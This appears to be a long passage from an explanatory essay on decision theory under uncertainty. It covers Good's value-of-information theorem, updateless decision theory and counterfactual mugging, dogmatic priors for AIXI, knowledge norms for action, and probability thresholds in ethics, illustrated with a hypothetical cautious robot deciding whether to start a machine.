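The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that free information never has a negative expected value for an agent of this kind. Torsell (2024), in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence*, sets out the proof. Let g(j, k) be what action j contributes to expected utility in the cases where the observation has result k. An agent that looks first can choose the best action for each result, while an agent that doesn't look has to choose one action for all of them. The theorem then follows from a simple inequality:

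Σₖ maxⱼ g(j, k) ≥ maxⱼ Σₖ g(j, k)

The two sides are equal only if some single action is best whatever the result. For the cautious robot, a first reading on its own is worth nothing, because even a "clear" result would leave the risk at 2.3%, above its 1.0% threshold, so the same action would be best either way. Two readings together are worth 0.41. A robot that valued its readings one at a time would not give up anything for the first, and so would never get to the second.

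Good was answering the philosopher A. J. Ayer's question of why anyone should prefer a probability based on more evidence. Janina Hosiasson, also a philosopher, had already worked on it in 1931, as Torsell describes. In her example, a card lies face down, and the chance that it is a jack, queen or king is 3/13. A closer look reveals a mark on its back, and only one in five marked cards is a jack, queen or king. Both probabilities are correct given the evidence behind them. The second is preferable because bets based on it do at least as well on average. Good applied this to evidence an agent already has by treating it as a record the agent can consult without giving anything up. On this view, the robot should use all its stored readings because doing so has the higher expected utility.

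The theorem holds only if the observation is free and does not change the situation, and if the agent responds to it by conditionalising and then maximising expected utility. Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, thinks the conclusion is clearly false when stated without such conditions. Ahmed and Salow, in *Don't Look Now*, argue that gathering free information is rational only when it is a way of making one's action depend on the answer to a question. *Can free evidence be bad?* shows that the theorem also does not extend to imprecise credences.

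Even when the conditions hold, the value is an expectation calculated from the agent's own credences, which can be wrong. Suppose the cautious robot believes that its sensor's errors are independent, but a smear on the lens makes the second reading always repeat the first. After one "clear" reading, the robot will always get another, conclude that the risk is 0.49%, and start. The true risk is still 2.3%, so starting loses 1.31 on average. The robot expected to gain 0.47 from the second reading, but it would have done better without that reading.

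### Planning in advance and deciding on the spot

An agent can decide what to do after the evidence arrives, or it can choose a policy beforehand and carry it out. In ordinary cases both methods lead to the same actions. Let f be a policy, so that f(e) is the action it prescribes after evidence e, and let u be the utility of an action in a state s. The expected utility of the whole policy is

EU(f) = Σₑ Σₛ P(s, e) × u(f(e), s)

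= Σₑ P(e) × [Σₛ P(s | e) × u(f(e), s)]

The expression in brackets is the expected utility of f(e) under the posterior after e, and it depends on no other part of the policy. The best policy therefore responds to each possible piece of evidence with the action that has the highest expected utility under the resulting posterior.

We can check this for the robot's four deterministic policies with one reading.

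| Policy | Expected utility if L = 20 | Expected utility if L = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Always start | −1.10 | −9.10 |
| Never start | 0 | 0 |
| Start on "clear" | 0.46 | −1.15 |
| Start on "blocked" | −1.56 | −7.96 |

The best policy is to start on "clear" if L is 20 and never to start if L is 100. The robot would reach the same decisions by comparing its posterior with the thresholds of 4.8% and 1.0%.

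The second line of the proof assumes that the agent faces each piece of evidence at most once, and that what it would do after one piece of evidence does not affect what happens after another. Either assumption can fail, and then the best policy may prescribe an action that looks wrong at the time of acting.

### The absent-minded driver

The economists Michele Piccione and Ariel Rubinstein published the first example in 1997. A driver will pass two junctions that look the same, and he can't remember whether he has already passed one. Leaving the road at the first junction pays 0, leaving at the second pays 4, and staying on the road pays 1. His information at both junctions is identical, so his policy can only be to continue with some probability p whenever he sees a junction. Wei Dai, in the LessWrong post *The Absent-Minded Driver*, gives the calculation from the start of the trip:

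EU(p) = 4p(1 − p) + p² = 4p − 3p²

This is highest at p = 2/3, where the trip is worth 1.33.

Now suppose the driver reaches a junction and reconsiders. He gets to the second junction p times for every time he gets to the first, so his credence that he is at the first should be 1/(1 + p). If he averages the value of his policy over the two places he might be, he gets

(8p − 6p²) / (1 + p)

which is highest when p is about 0.53. But a driver who follows this advice earns only 1.28 per trip. One of the comments on Wei Dai's post identifies the error: the formula counts a trip that passes both junctions twice, although the driver is paid once.

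In *The Absent-Minded Driver*, Robert Aumann, Sergiu Hart and Motty Perry accept that the considerations at the two stages differ, but they think a more careful calculation removes the conflict. On their account, the driver at a junction treats his behaviour at the other junction as settled. If his policy is to continue with probability 2/3, his credence that he is at the first junction is 0.6. Continuing now is worth 2 at the first junction and 1 at the second, or 1.6 on average. Leaving now is worth 0 at the first and 4 at the second, which also averages 1.6, so he has no reason to abandon his policy.

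The driver also has no reason to prefer continuing with probability 2/3, since under his posterior both actions are equally good. The calculation supports that policy only if he has already adopted it. If he can't randomise, it doesn't support even his best policy, which is always to continue and earns 1. Under that policy, he would have a credence of 1/2 in each location when he reached a junction, and would expect 2 from leaving. If he acts on this, he will leave at the first junction and earn nothing. Milano and Perea propose a different solution, in which the driver first reasons about whether he would be absent-minded at the first exit, the second or both.

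### Counterfactual mugging

The driver faces the same evidence twice. In *Counterfactual Mugging*, Vladimir Nesov's 2009 post on LessWrong, what the agent does after one piece of evidence affects what it gets after another. Omega, an honest and perfect predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks the agent for $100. If it lands heads, Omega pays the agent $10,000, but only if the agent would have handed over the $100 after tails. The agent learns of this arrangement only after the coin has landed tails.

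Under its posterior, the agent should refuse. The coin has landed, it will never get the $10,000, and paying gains it nothing. Before the toss, a policy of paying would have been worth

0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950

and a policy of refusing would have been worth nothing. Conditionalisation is not at fault here, since the agent is right to be certain of tails. The proof fails because the payoff after heads depends on what the policy prescribes after tails, so the agent can't evaluate each part of the policy separately.

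### The case for updateless decision theory

One response is to let the agent choose a whole policy by its prior and then carry it out whatever happens. Wei Dai proposed this in *Towards a New Decision Theory* in August 2009, in a post that, as Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of decision theory* notes, doesn't yet use the name "updateless decision theory". Dai asks the reader to imagine being a program that knows its own source code, receives a string containing all its memories and observations, and has to choose an output. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, states the rule formally. For every possible mapping f from inputs to outputs, the program computes

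EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

where the sum runs over possible histories of the world E, and M(f, E) is the program's credence that history E will occur if it implements f. It picks the mapping with the highest total and looks up the output for the input it has received.

The program's output still depends on its evidence. An updateless robot with L at 20 starts on "clear" and waits on "blocked", as an updating robot does. The two kinds of agent differ only where the proof fails, as when the updateless driver continues with probability 2/3 and the updateless agent pays Omega.

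The main argument for the theory is that its agents do better by the standard they all accept at the start. A variant of the mugging shows that this need not involve a gamble. Suppose Omega asks for $100 however the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would also have paid if it had landed the other way. An agent that pays is certain to end up with $9,900, while one that refuses is certain to get nothing. Yet paying the $100 causes nothing good to happen, whichever way the coin has landed.

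Another argument for not updating concerns stability. An agent that updates would refuse to pay Omega, but would have agreed if asked beforehand. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an AI system with this inconsistency has an incentive to modify itself, which is risky. An updateless agent has no such incentive, because it already does what it would have committed itself to doing.

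Defenders of conditionalisation who use the Dutch strategy argument or Greaves and Wallace's accuracy argument judge an update rule as a plan, before the evidence arrives. If they accept that standard for beliefs, they need a reason to reject it for an agent's actions.

### Replies

Schwarz offers a reason in *On Functional Decision Theory*, a critique of a closely related theory by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. He discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which a predictor offers an agent two transparent boxes. One contains $1,000. The other contains $1 million if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and is otherwise empty. Whatever the agent sees, it gets $1,000 more by taking both, so Schwarz concludes that taking both is rational. He grants that almost everyone who takes one box leaves with $1 million and that most who take both leave with $1,000, but he thinks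 those who take one box are rewarded for acting irrationally.

The disagreement is therefore about whether we should evaluate the act or the policy. Refusing Omega is rational if we evaluate the act given what the agent now knows, whereas paying is rational if we evaluate the policy. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* suggests that paying is better understood as cooperation with one's past self. On this view, the agent should still pay, but we no longer have to say that ordinary decision theory gets the case wrong.

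A different reply, from the comments on Nesov's post, uses a second predictor called No-mega, which gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. An agent that might meet either should compare the two. If the probability of meeting No-mega is q, paying Omega is the better policy when

4,950 × (1 − q) > 10,000 × q

or when q is below about 33%. A natural answer is that Omega is standing right there, so No-mega no longer matters. But the agent knows this only from its evidence. An updateless agent has to use the probabilities it had before either of them appeared, and someone has to decide which moment counts as "before".

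*Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* develops this into a more general objection. According to the paper, updateless theorists disagree about how far back the agent should go. In the most thorough version, the agent keeps every commitment it would have made before it existed, when it knew nothing about the universe. Any mistake in its prior then governs what it does later. In the mugging, a policy of paying has the higher expected value whenever the prior credence in heads is above 1/101. Suppose the "coin" is really a mathematical claim that the agent once gave a 2% chance of being true and has since proved false. If its policy treats mathematical beliefs like other beliefs, the agent will still hand over the $100 for the sake of something that could never have happened.

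The choice between these theories matters in practice for anyone who wants an agent's information to limit its actions. Paying Omega satisfies the information limit, because the payment depends only on what the agent has observed, but it fails every test based on the current posterior. After tails, paying means a certain loss of $100 with no gain, so a guardrail that computed the expected loss would block the payment.

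### Partial and open-minded versions

An agent could be updateless about only some facts, committing to disregard those and update on the rest. With three facts, there are eight possible commitments. *Existing UDTs test the limits of Bayesianism (and consistency)* favors a different compromise, in which the agent uses everything it now knows to choose a policy for the future. Such an agent would pay Omega if it had considered the offer before the toss, but it wouldn't make commitments on behalf of an earlier, more ignorant self. Some of the difficulty remains, because an agent that can rewrite itself from the moment of its creation may fix its policy before it has learned anything.

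*Open-minded updatelessness* deals with a problem that misspecification causes for updating, where an agent's prior lacks a hypothesis altogether. Its example is the game of Chicken, in which two drivers race towards each other and each can swerve or carry on. Alice's opponent predicts her policy perfectly and will swerve if she is committed to carrying on no matter what, so she makes that commitment. The possibility that the opponent is crazy and will carry on regardless doesn't occur to her until she sees it carry on.

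A closed-minded Alice keeps her commitment and crashes, while an open-minded Alice asks what prior she should have had if she had thought of crazy opponents, and follows the policy that would have been best under that prior. Suppose that winning is worth 1, swerving alone is worth −1 and a crash is worth −10. Keeping the commitment is then the better policy if the prior probability of a crazy opponent is below 2/11, or about 18%. If Alice decides that this prior should have been 50%, she swerves.

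A sane opponent can exploit this by carrying on to make Alice think of crazy opponents, because it predicts that she will then swerve. *Open-minded updatelessness* shows that an agent whose awareness can grow can't in general both follow the best policy under its revised prior and be safe from this kind of exploitation. The post favours following the best policy. This sacrifices part of what made updatelessness attractive, which was that others couldn't exploit it.

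Another line of work keeps updating but changes the agent's beliefs about where it is. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, study causal decision theory, which counts only the effects that an action causes. In the usual version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can't see into the second box, this theory recommends taking both. But if the predictor works by simulating the agent, the agent can't be sure that it isn't the simulation. With a credence of 1/2 in that, taking one box is better by

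0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

because a simulated agent's choice causes the predictor to fill the box.

The same reasoning would cover counterfactual mugging if Omega made its prediction by running a simulation that is told "tails". The agent's evidence would then be that it has been told "tails", which doesn't settle how the coin landed. If the agent thinks it is equally likely to be the simulation or the real agent, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as before the toss. The policy and the posterior no longer conflict, because the agent has conditionalised on what it observed.

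Cooper and colleagues prove that this approach works whenever other parts of the world depend smoothly on the agent's policy. In those cases, there are credences under which causal decision theory permits the best advance policy, though it may permit worse ones too. If a small change in the policy can change the rest of the world abruptly, no reasonable account of such credences always works. The credences can also be surprising. In one example, a woman must decide whether to testify against her twin, who reasons much as she does and makes the choice twice. To get the right answer, the woman models each of her twin's choices as the result of three simulations of herself, and so assigns a probability of only 1/7 to being the real woman.

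Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent might think this way even about a predictor that runs no simulation, because the prediction matches what the agent does. In that case, the agent's credence would be based on a view about personal identity, since nothing the agent has observed supports it.

### How much does updating forbid if the prior is free?

Mistaken priors are a problem for agents that update as well as for updateless ones. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) examined AIXI, an idealised agent that updates perfectly and maximises expected utility, and found that a suitable prior can make it do almost anything. AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000, receives observations and rewards, and it considers every environment that a computer program could generate. A universal prior gives each of these environments some positive probability,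 so AIXI's hypotheses include the true environment if the world is computable. AIXI then takes the action with the highest expected future reward.

Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior makes AIXI follow any computable policy they choose. They add a special hypothesis to an ordinary universal prior. Under this hypothesis, the world behaves as the ordinary prior predicts as long as the agent keeps to the chosen policy, but the first departure leads to hell, their term for zero reward forever. They weight this hypothesis and the ordinary prior in the ratio 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. With rewards between 0 and 1 and ε at 0.1, the agent is 91% confident that departing from the policy leads to hell, so it can expect at most 0.09 from departing. If it expects the chosen policy to earn more than 0.1, keeping to the policy is the only rational action.

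If the robot has a prior of this kind in favour of never starting the machine, it leaves the machine off every day. This earns 0.2, whereas starting clear machines would earn 0.9. Each day the robot observes exactly what both hypotheses predicted, so its credence in hell stays at 91%. The influence of a prior normally fades as observations accumulate, but only if the hypotheses assign them different probabilities. The robot would have to start the machine to make such an observation. It therefore never starts the machine, even though its prior gives the true hypothesis some probability, it conditionalises without error, and it predicts its own rewards correctly.

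If the agent cares only about a fixed number of steps, then for every policy there is a universal prior that makes it the only rational one, as long as the agent has followed it so far. Leike and Hutter also construct a single prior under which all policies are equally good. Under this prior, the world scrambles each action with a random key before responding, so no action changes what the agent expects during its lifetime. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior", which stops a computable relative of AIXI from acting at all.

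So without a restriction on the prior, requiring an agent to conditionalise and then maximise expected utility doesn't rule out any pattern of behaviour. If the robot refuses to start any machine, an observer can't tell from its actions whether it has updated correctly.

Other standards of rationality don't supply the missing restriction. A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in some. Leike and Hutter prove that every policy meets this standard, because for any policy and any rival, there is some environment where the policy earns more reward. Scoring policies by their average reward across all environments doesn't help either, since the average depends on the same choice of prior.

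A more promising idea is to allow only natural priors. AIXI's prior usually gives more weight to environments that shorter programs can generate, so it depends on the programming language. The dogmatic prior amounts to choosing a language in which the world with the hell in it has a very short program. Requiring easy translation between the chosen language and some standard one may not rule this out. With ε at 0.1, running the ordinary language on the dogmatic one takes at most 4 extra bits, and the translation in the other direction is also short if the favoured policy is simple. Leike and Hutter point out that the requirement also just moves the problem to the choice of the standard language.

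These results have exceptions. A Bayesian agent eventually acts optimally if no mistake in its environment is permanent and it plans far enough ahead. An agent that plans only one step ahead is also unaffected by the dogmatic prior in simple prediction tasks, because it ignores the later penalties that the prior predicts.

In other cases, the remedy is to make the agent explore more than it would by maximizing expected utility. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) mentions Thompson sampling, in which the agent picks a hypothesis at random according to its posterior and acts for a while as if it were true. The dogmatic robot would then act on the ordinary prior about one time in eleven, and could soon learn that starting a clear machine is harmless. Leike and Hutter discuss another method, BayesExp, whose average performance converges to the best available under any universal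 prior. But that can mean the best still available after the agent has fallen into a trap it can't leave. BayesExp also has to take exploratory actions that the agent itself considers very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. To escape its bad prior, the robot would have to start a machine while 91% sure that doing so will permanently end all reward.

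## Why can a belief be justified when acting on it is not?

In expected utility theory, whether an agent should act depends on how confident it is and what is at stake. In everyday life, we often judge actions by what the agent knew. Suppose Hannah leads her friend Sarah down the wrong street because she has a hunch that their restaurant is there. Sarah will complain that Hannah didn't know where it was, not that her confidence was too low. In *Knowledge and Action*, Hawthorne and Stanley think such complaints are correct, and that knowing a claim is what entitles an agent to act on it.

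Hawthorne and Stanley's main example is a lottery with 10,000 tickets and a $5,000 prize. Someone offers a ticket holder one cent for their ticket. The holder reasons that the ticket will lose, so keeping it will bring nothing, while selling it will bring a cent. This reasoning is absurd, although the holder can be 99.99% sure that the ticket will lose. Hawthorne and Stanley attribute this to the holder not *knowing* that it will lose.

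Credences can also explain why the holder should refuse, since the ticket is worth 50 cents on average. So Hawthorne and Stanley add a case in which the holder should sell, because the ticket has an expected return of $2 and someone offers $5. A holder who sells *because the ticket will lose* has still reasoned badly, since the same reasoning would have led them to sell for a cent. Someone who thinks only credences matter can reply that the mistake was to round 99.99% up to certainty, which is a mistake on any view of knowledge.

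### Knowledge as a licence to act

Hawthorne and Stanley defend the principle that when the best option depends on whether a claim is true, it is appropriate to treat the claim as a reason for acting if and only if you know it. The robot faces such a choice, because it should start a clear machine and leave a blocked one off. After one "clear" reading, it has a credence of 97.7% that the machine is clear, but it plausibly doesn't know that it is clear, any more than the ticket holder knows that the ticket will lose. It therefore can't use "the machine is clear" as a premise.

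The robot may still be able to start the machine. Hawthorne and Stanley discuss a driver at a fork who thinks the restaurant is probably on the left. Turning left is rational, and the driver can give a known fact as the reason, such as that three out of five people pointed that way. Similarly, the robot could start the machine because it knows that the sensor read "clear", how often the sensor errs, and how rarely machines jam. So the principle limits what an agent may use as a premise more than what it may do.

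This partly answers Schwarz's objection that people constantly make rational decisions without knowing which option will turn out best. But the robot now has to know its error rates and its prior, which is a demanding requirement. Hawthorne and Stanley accept a similar consequence for people. Someone who takes an umbrella because of a 40% credence in rain, without knowing that there is a chance of rain, excusably violates their norm.

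Their critics think this relies too much on excuses. Brown (2008), in *Subject-Sensitive Invariantism and the Knowledge Norm for Practical Reasoning*, imagines a woman who checks a timetable online and relies on the 12:20 express to get her to lunch. A hacker has replaced the timetable with last season's, which happens to list the same train. Her belief is justified, but it isn't knowledge because it is true only by luck. Brown thinks the woman was right to rely on it, and that it is a mistake to say she broke a rule but was blameless.

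A natural alternative is to require only justified belief. Littlejohn (2009) reports in *On Treating Something as a Reason for Action* that epistemologists were "lining up" to make this kind of change. But an agent may not need even justified belief. Gao (2017) points out in *Rational action without knowledge (and vice versa)* that scientists can appropriately rely on a theory they believe to be false if it is close enough to the truth for the job.

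### The surgeon who already knows

Brown also argues that knowing something isn't always enough to justify acting on it. In Brown's example, a surgeon examines a patient in the morning and decides to remove the diseased left kidney that afternoon. Once the patient is anaesthetised, she reads the notes before operating. A student asks a nurse whether the surgeon even knows which kidney it is. The nurse answers that of course she does, but she shouldn't operate before checking, given how bad it would be to remove the wrong one.

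The surgeon has both knowledge and a justified belief, so switching from one standard to the other doesn't help. The philosopher Mikkel Gerken has proposed that the warrant an agent needs for a claim, roughly how well supported it must be, depends on the practical context. What the surgeon remembers from the morning is enough for telling a colleague about the case but not for making the first cut.

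Others still require knowledge for action but set a stricter standard. Schulz (2021), in *Practical reasoning and degrees of outright belief*, holds that relying on a claim requires a stronger level of knowledge when more is at stake. *Certainty in Action* requires certainty instead of knowledge, and lets what counts as certain vary with the context.

The same conclusion follows more directly from credences. Suppose the surgeon is 99.9% sure that it is the left kidney, that the notes would reveal any mistake, and that removing the wrong kidney is 100,000 times as bad as a minute's delay. The expected harm of operating at once is then equal to 100 minutes of delay, whereas checking the notes takes one minute. The same kind of calculation showed that a second sensor reading was worth taking.

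| What entitles an agent to rely on a claim | The surgeon and "it is the left kidney" | The ticket holder and "it will lose" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge | May rely on it, unless high stakes remove her knowledge | May not |
| Justified belief | May rely on it | May rely on it, unless statistics alone can't justify a belief |
| Warrant that rises with the stakes | Should check first | Needs more warrant than the odds provide |
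| Credence alone | Should check, because checking is cheap | Should keep the ticket, which is worth 50 cents |

The last row doesn't show whether either of them may use the claim as a premise. On this view they never have to, because they can put its probability into the calculation instead. That is easier for a programmed agent than for a surgeon, who can hardly assign a probability to everything she believes.

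### Do the stakes change what an agent knows?

The philosophers Jeremy Fantl and Matthew McGrath respond to cases like the surgeon's by saying that knowledge itself depends on the stakes. In the usual example, someone wants to deposit a cheque on a Friday and finds a long queue. The bank was open on a Saturday two weeks ago. If the deposit isn't urgent, the customer can come back on Saturday, but if there will be serious trouble unless the cheque goes in before Monday, the customer should first check whether the bank will be open.

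Fantl and McGrath's principle, as Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Knowledge in an Uncertain World* gives it from their 2009 book, is that if you know something, it is warranted enough to justify you in doing anything at all. The argument then runs as follows:

1. When the stakes are high, "the bank will be open" isn't warranted enough to justify coming back on Saturday.
2. So the customer with a lot at stake doesn't know that the bank will be open.
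3. The customer with little at stake has the same evidence and does know.
4. So what people know depends partly on what is at stake for them.

The conclusion has an odd consequence for the robot. Suppose a credence of 97.7% in a true claim can sometimes be enough for knowledge. When a jam would be 20 times as bad as a successful start is good, the robot may start, and it can know that the machine is clear. Then an operator reaches into the machine, which makes a jam 100 times as bad as a successful start is good. The robot should now wait, so it no longer knows that the machine is clear, although neither the machine nor the reading has changed.

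Brown rejects the principle. On her view, both customers can know that the bank will be open, but the one with more at stake needs more than knowledge before acting, such as being able to rule out a change in opening hours. The stakes then affect only what the customer may do.

Hawthorne and Stanley accept Fantl and McGrath's principle but think their explanation of it is backwards. They say that waiting until Saturday is irrational because the customer doesn't know that the bank will be open, whereas Fantl and McGrath say that the customer doesn't know because waiting would be irrational. Hawthorne and Stanley also worry about combining claims. Suppose someone is 90% sure that one law is in force, 90% sure that another is, and 80% sure that both are. An action might be worth the risk of one fine but not of two. Fantl and McGrath's approach could then imply that this person knows each law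 is in force but doesn't know that both are, even after combining the two claims.

To avoid this, Hawthorne and Stanley assign probability 1 to everything an agent knows. But if the robot assigns probability 1 to the machine being clear, it should start the machine however terrible a jam would be. They suggest either that high stakes can destroy knowledge, or that an agent that accepts such a gamble does the right thing but shows bad character, because it would also gamble when it only seemed to know.

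Brown gives an example that is a problem for both. Liz knows that she was born in England. Someone offers her a bet that pays a million millionths of a penny if she was, and costs her £3 if she wasn't. She would be irrational to accept, but a £3 stake is too small to stop her from knowing where she was born. The appeal to character doesn't help much either. A habit of taking such bets is a flaw only if Liz could easily be wrong about such things, in which case she doesn't know them.

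For an agent that updates by conditionalisation, Brown's view is much easier to adopt. Conditionalisation can never lower a credence of 1, so an agent that became certain of everything it knew would need another rule to become less certain when the stakes rose. An agent that keeps its credence at 97.7% only has to change its threshold for acting.

### What is best and what the evidence supports

An agent can also have good reason to choose an option that it is certain isn't the best one. In a 1991 example by the philosopher Frank Jackson, a doctor has three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will bring partial relief. Of drugs B and C, one will cure the patient completely and the other will kill him, but the doctor can't tell which is which. The doctor should obviously prescribe A, despite being certain that either B or C is the best drug.

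Suppose a cure is worth 100, partial relief 80, and death −1,000. Drug A has an expected utility of 80, while B and C each have

0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × (−1,000) = −450

Choosing whatever is most likely to be best is therefore a terrible rule here. It excludes Drug A, which has no chance of being best, and favors the other two, which each have a 50% chance.

The miners case has the same structure. Ten miners are together in either shaft A or shaft B, and floodwater is rising. Rescuers have enough sandbags to block one shaft. Blocking the right shaft saves all ten, blocking the wrong one kills all ten, and blocking neither lets in enough water to kill one miner. If the shafts are equally likely, blocking one saves five miners on average, whereas blocking neither saves nine for certain. Blocking shaft A is better only when the probability that the miners are there exceeds 90%.

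It's hard to deny that the rescuers should block neither shaft. But it also seems true that if the miners are in A, the rescuers ought to block A, and if the miners are in B, the rescuers ought to block B. Since the miners are in one or the other, it appears to follow that the rescuers ought to block one of the shafts. Niko Kolodny and John MacFarlane avoid the contradiction by giving up modus ponens for conditionals like these. Modus ponens is the rule that lets us infer Q from P and "if P, then Q".

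We can keep the rule if "ought" has two meanings. Given the facts, the rescuers ought to block whichever shaft the miners are in, but given the evidence they ought to block neither. *Risk, Ignorance, and What We Ought to Do* also keeps the rule, but holds that in cases like this we cannot know what we ought to do, and that expected utility theory does not help us find out for one-off decisions.

That may be so, but the rescuers still have to decide what to do with the sandbags. They cannot follow the policy "block the shaft the miners are in", just as the robot cannot follow "start the machine if it is clear", because neither knows the fact its policy depends on. The facts still matter to the rescuers, since finding out where the miners are would let them save one more life.

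### Putting knowledge into a logic of obligation

Logicians have tried to write this distinction into formal rules. Stit logic, short for "seeing to it that", describes what agents bring about by their choices. In John Horty's version, each possible course of events has a value, and an agent ought to bring about whatever all of its best available actions would bring about. Adding an operator for knowledge causes problems, which Horty set out in three puzzles about a hidden coin. Broersen and Ramírez Abarca (2018), in *Formalising Oughts and Practical Knowledge without Resorting to Action Types*, present one of them with these payoffs:

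| Action | Coin shows heads | Coin shows tails |
|---|---|---|
| Bet on heads | €10 | €0 |
| Refrain | €10 | €10 |

The agent should plainly refrain, since betting can't win more than refraining and might win nothing. But the logic doesn't yield this conclusion. It says that the agent ought to refrain if the coin shows tails, but not if it shows heads, because then both actions are equally good. Since the agent can't see the coin, it doesn't know that it ought to refrain.

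Broersen and Ramírez Abarca add a second, "subjective" ought, which compares actions across all the situations the agent can't tell apart. Roughly,

action X is subjectively no better than action Y if, in every situation the agent can't rule out, no outcome of X is better than any outcome of Y

If this holds in one direction only, Y beats X. The agent subjectively ought to bring about any outcome that every one of its unbeaten actions would bring about. Refraining beats betting here, so the agent subjectively ought to refrain, and it knows this. Its objective obligations still depend on how the coin landed.

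The new operator also satisfies a version of the principle that "ought" implies "can", on which an agent subjectively ought to bring something about only if it can do so knowingly. In another of the puzzles, the agent has to bet on heads or tails, and only a correct bet pays. The agent knows that it objectively ought to win, but it can't work out from this which way to bet. The subjective ought doesn't require it to win, because it can't knowingly do so.

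Horty and Pacuit (2017), in *Action Types in Stit Semantics*, deal with the puzzles differently, by adding types of action, such as betting on heads, which can have different results on different occasions. Ramírez Abarca and Broersen (2019), in *A Logic of Objective and Subjective Oughts*, argue that this makes the logic harder to axiomatise. They want axioms so that theorem-proving software can test the ethical behaviour of AI systems.

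The miners puzzle shows the limits of this approach without probabilities. In *Logics of Responsibility*, Ramírez Abarca (2023) notes that Horty's puzzles contain the same conflict. If we score each action by the number of miners it saves, the objective ought implies that the rescuers know they ought to block a shaft. The subjective ought removes that conclusion, but it doesn't imply that they ought to block neither. No action beats the rest, because each saves fewer miners than some alternative in at least one situation. The rescuers need credences to get an answer. *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (2021) adds them by basing an agent's obligations on the actions that are best given its beliefs. If the miners are equally likely to be in either shaft, the rescuers then ought to block neither.

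### A high probability of guilt

Credences have handled the cases so far well, but they do worse when the action is to blame or punish someone. Buchak compares two lawsuits over accidents at night in *Belief, Credence, and Norms*. In the first, a blue bus hits a car, and the Blue Bus Company owns 80% of the city's blue buses. In the second, a green bus hits a car, and two companies own equal numbers of green buses. A witness who is right 75% of the time says the bus belonged to the Green Bus Company.

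A civil court is supposed to decide for whichever side is more likely to be right. Yet most courts would reject the first claim if it rested on the 80% figure alone, while the second could succeed even though its evidence supports a lower credence.

The same thing happens outside court. Suppose your phone disappears from a room where you left only Jake and Barbara. If you know that men are ten times as likely as women to steal phones, your credence that Jake took it should be about 91%. Buchak thinks you still shouldn't believe that he did or blame him for it. Now suppose that men and women are equally likely to steal phones, but a witness who is right 90% of the time tells you she saw Jake take it. Then you could believe that he did, although your credence would be slightly lower.

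One possible explanation is that the witness's report depends on what Jake did. If he hadn't taken the phone, she probably wouldn't have said that he had, but he would still have been a man. Buchak argues that an agent's credences don't generally reflect this difference, because probabilities alone don't distinguish causes from correlations. In the bus cases, the credence based on statistics is no more fragile than the other one. If a new witness who is right 75% of the time names the other company, the credence falls from 80% to 57% in the first case, which rests on statistics, and from 75% to 50% in the second.

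Blame also doesn't increase with credence the way the value of a bet does. Suppose stealing from a hungry orphan deserves 100 units of blame and stealing a chocolate bar deserves 1. If our credence that someone robbed the orphan is 20%, the expected blame is 20 units, far more than for someone who almost certainly took the chocolate. But we blame the second person a little and the first not at all. Buchak concludes that blame requires a belief that the person did it, and that the seriousness of the act then determines how much blame they get.

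A defender of expected utility can add the unfairness of judging people by their group to the harms of blaming someone. Buchak replies that a high enough probability of guilt would then outweigh this unfairness, but she thinks it would be wrong to blame someone even if 99.9% of people in the same group were thieves.

*Statistical Evidence* (2022) takes the opposite view, that statistics alone should be enough to convict in a criminal trial or decide a civil one. This view has some merit, since courts that always held the Blue Bus Company responsible in such cases would be wrong 20% of the time, compared with 25% when they relied on the witness in the green bus cases. But the company would also have to pay for every accident caused by an unidentified blue bus, including the 20% caused by its rival's buses.

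Buchak accepts betting on statistics, and thinks you should prefer a bet on the Blue Bus Company's guilt to one on the Green Bus Company's. So whether the robot should start a machine doesn't depend on whether its 2.3% figure comes from a sensor or from records of how often such machines jam. The source would matter if the robot were going to report a particular technician for causing a jam. Some actions fall in between, such as a shopkeeper keeping an extra eye on a teenager, which may be a sensible way to protect the stock but also treats the teenager as untrustworthy.

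### Rights and probability thresholds

Many people believe that some acts, such as intentionally killing an innocent person, are wrong however much good they would do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* notes that such principles are hard to extend to acts that carry only a risk, perhaps a tiny one, of killing someone innocent.

In a 2006 example from Jackson and Michael Smith, a skier is about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save them is to shoot the skier. We don't know whether the skier is doing it on purpose. If so, shooting may be permissible, but if not, the skier is innocent. If any chance of innocence were enough to rule out shooting, we could never use force against anyone, because we are never completely certain of guilt.

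The obvious solution is a threshold. Suppose we may shoot only if the probability that the skier is innocent is below 5%. Now there are two skiers, each about to set off a separate avalanche, and each has an independent 4% chance of being innocent. We may shoot the first, and we may shoot the second. But the chance that at least one of them is innocent is

1 − 0.96² ≈ 7.8%

which is above the threshold. So each shooting is permissible, but shooting both is not.

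Aboodi, Borer and Enoch reply in *Deontology, individualism, and uncertainty* that rights belong to individual people. Each skier has a right not to be killed if innocent, and the threshold applies to each of them separately. There is no third person with a 7.8% chance of being innocent who could complain about the pair of shootings. A threshold for each person also sensibly treats stopping both skiers with a single rockfall the same as stopping them with two shots, since the risk to each skier is the same. A threshold for each act would forbid the rockfall and permit the shots.

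The reply is harder to accept when the numbers are large. A court system that convicted 1,000 people, each with a 4% chance of being innocent, would punish about 40 innocent people. No defendant would have a stronger complaint than if the court had tried only one case, but we might still want the system to demand better evidence. The robot's owner faced a similar choice between limiting the risk of each start and limiting the risk of all 25 together, but the owner could add up the losses without overriding anyone's rights.

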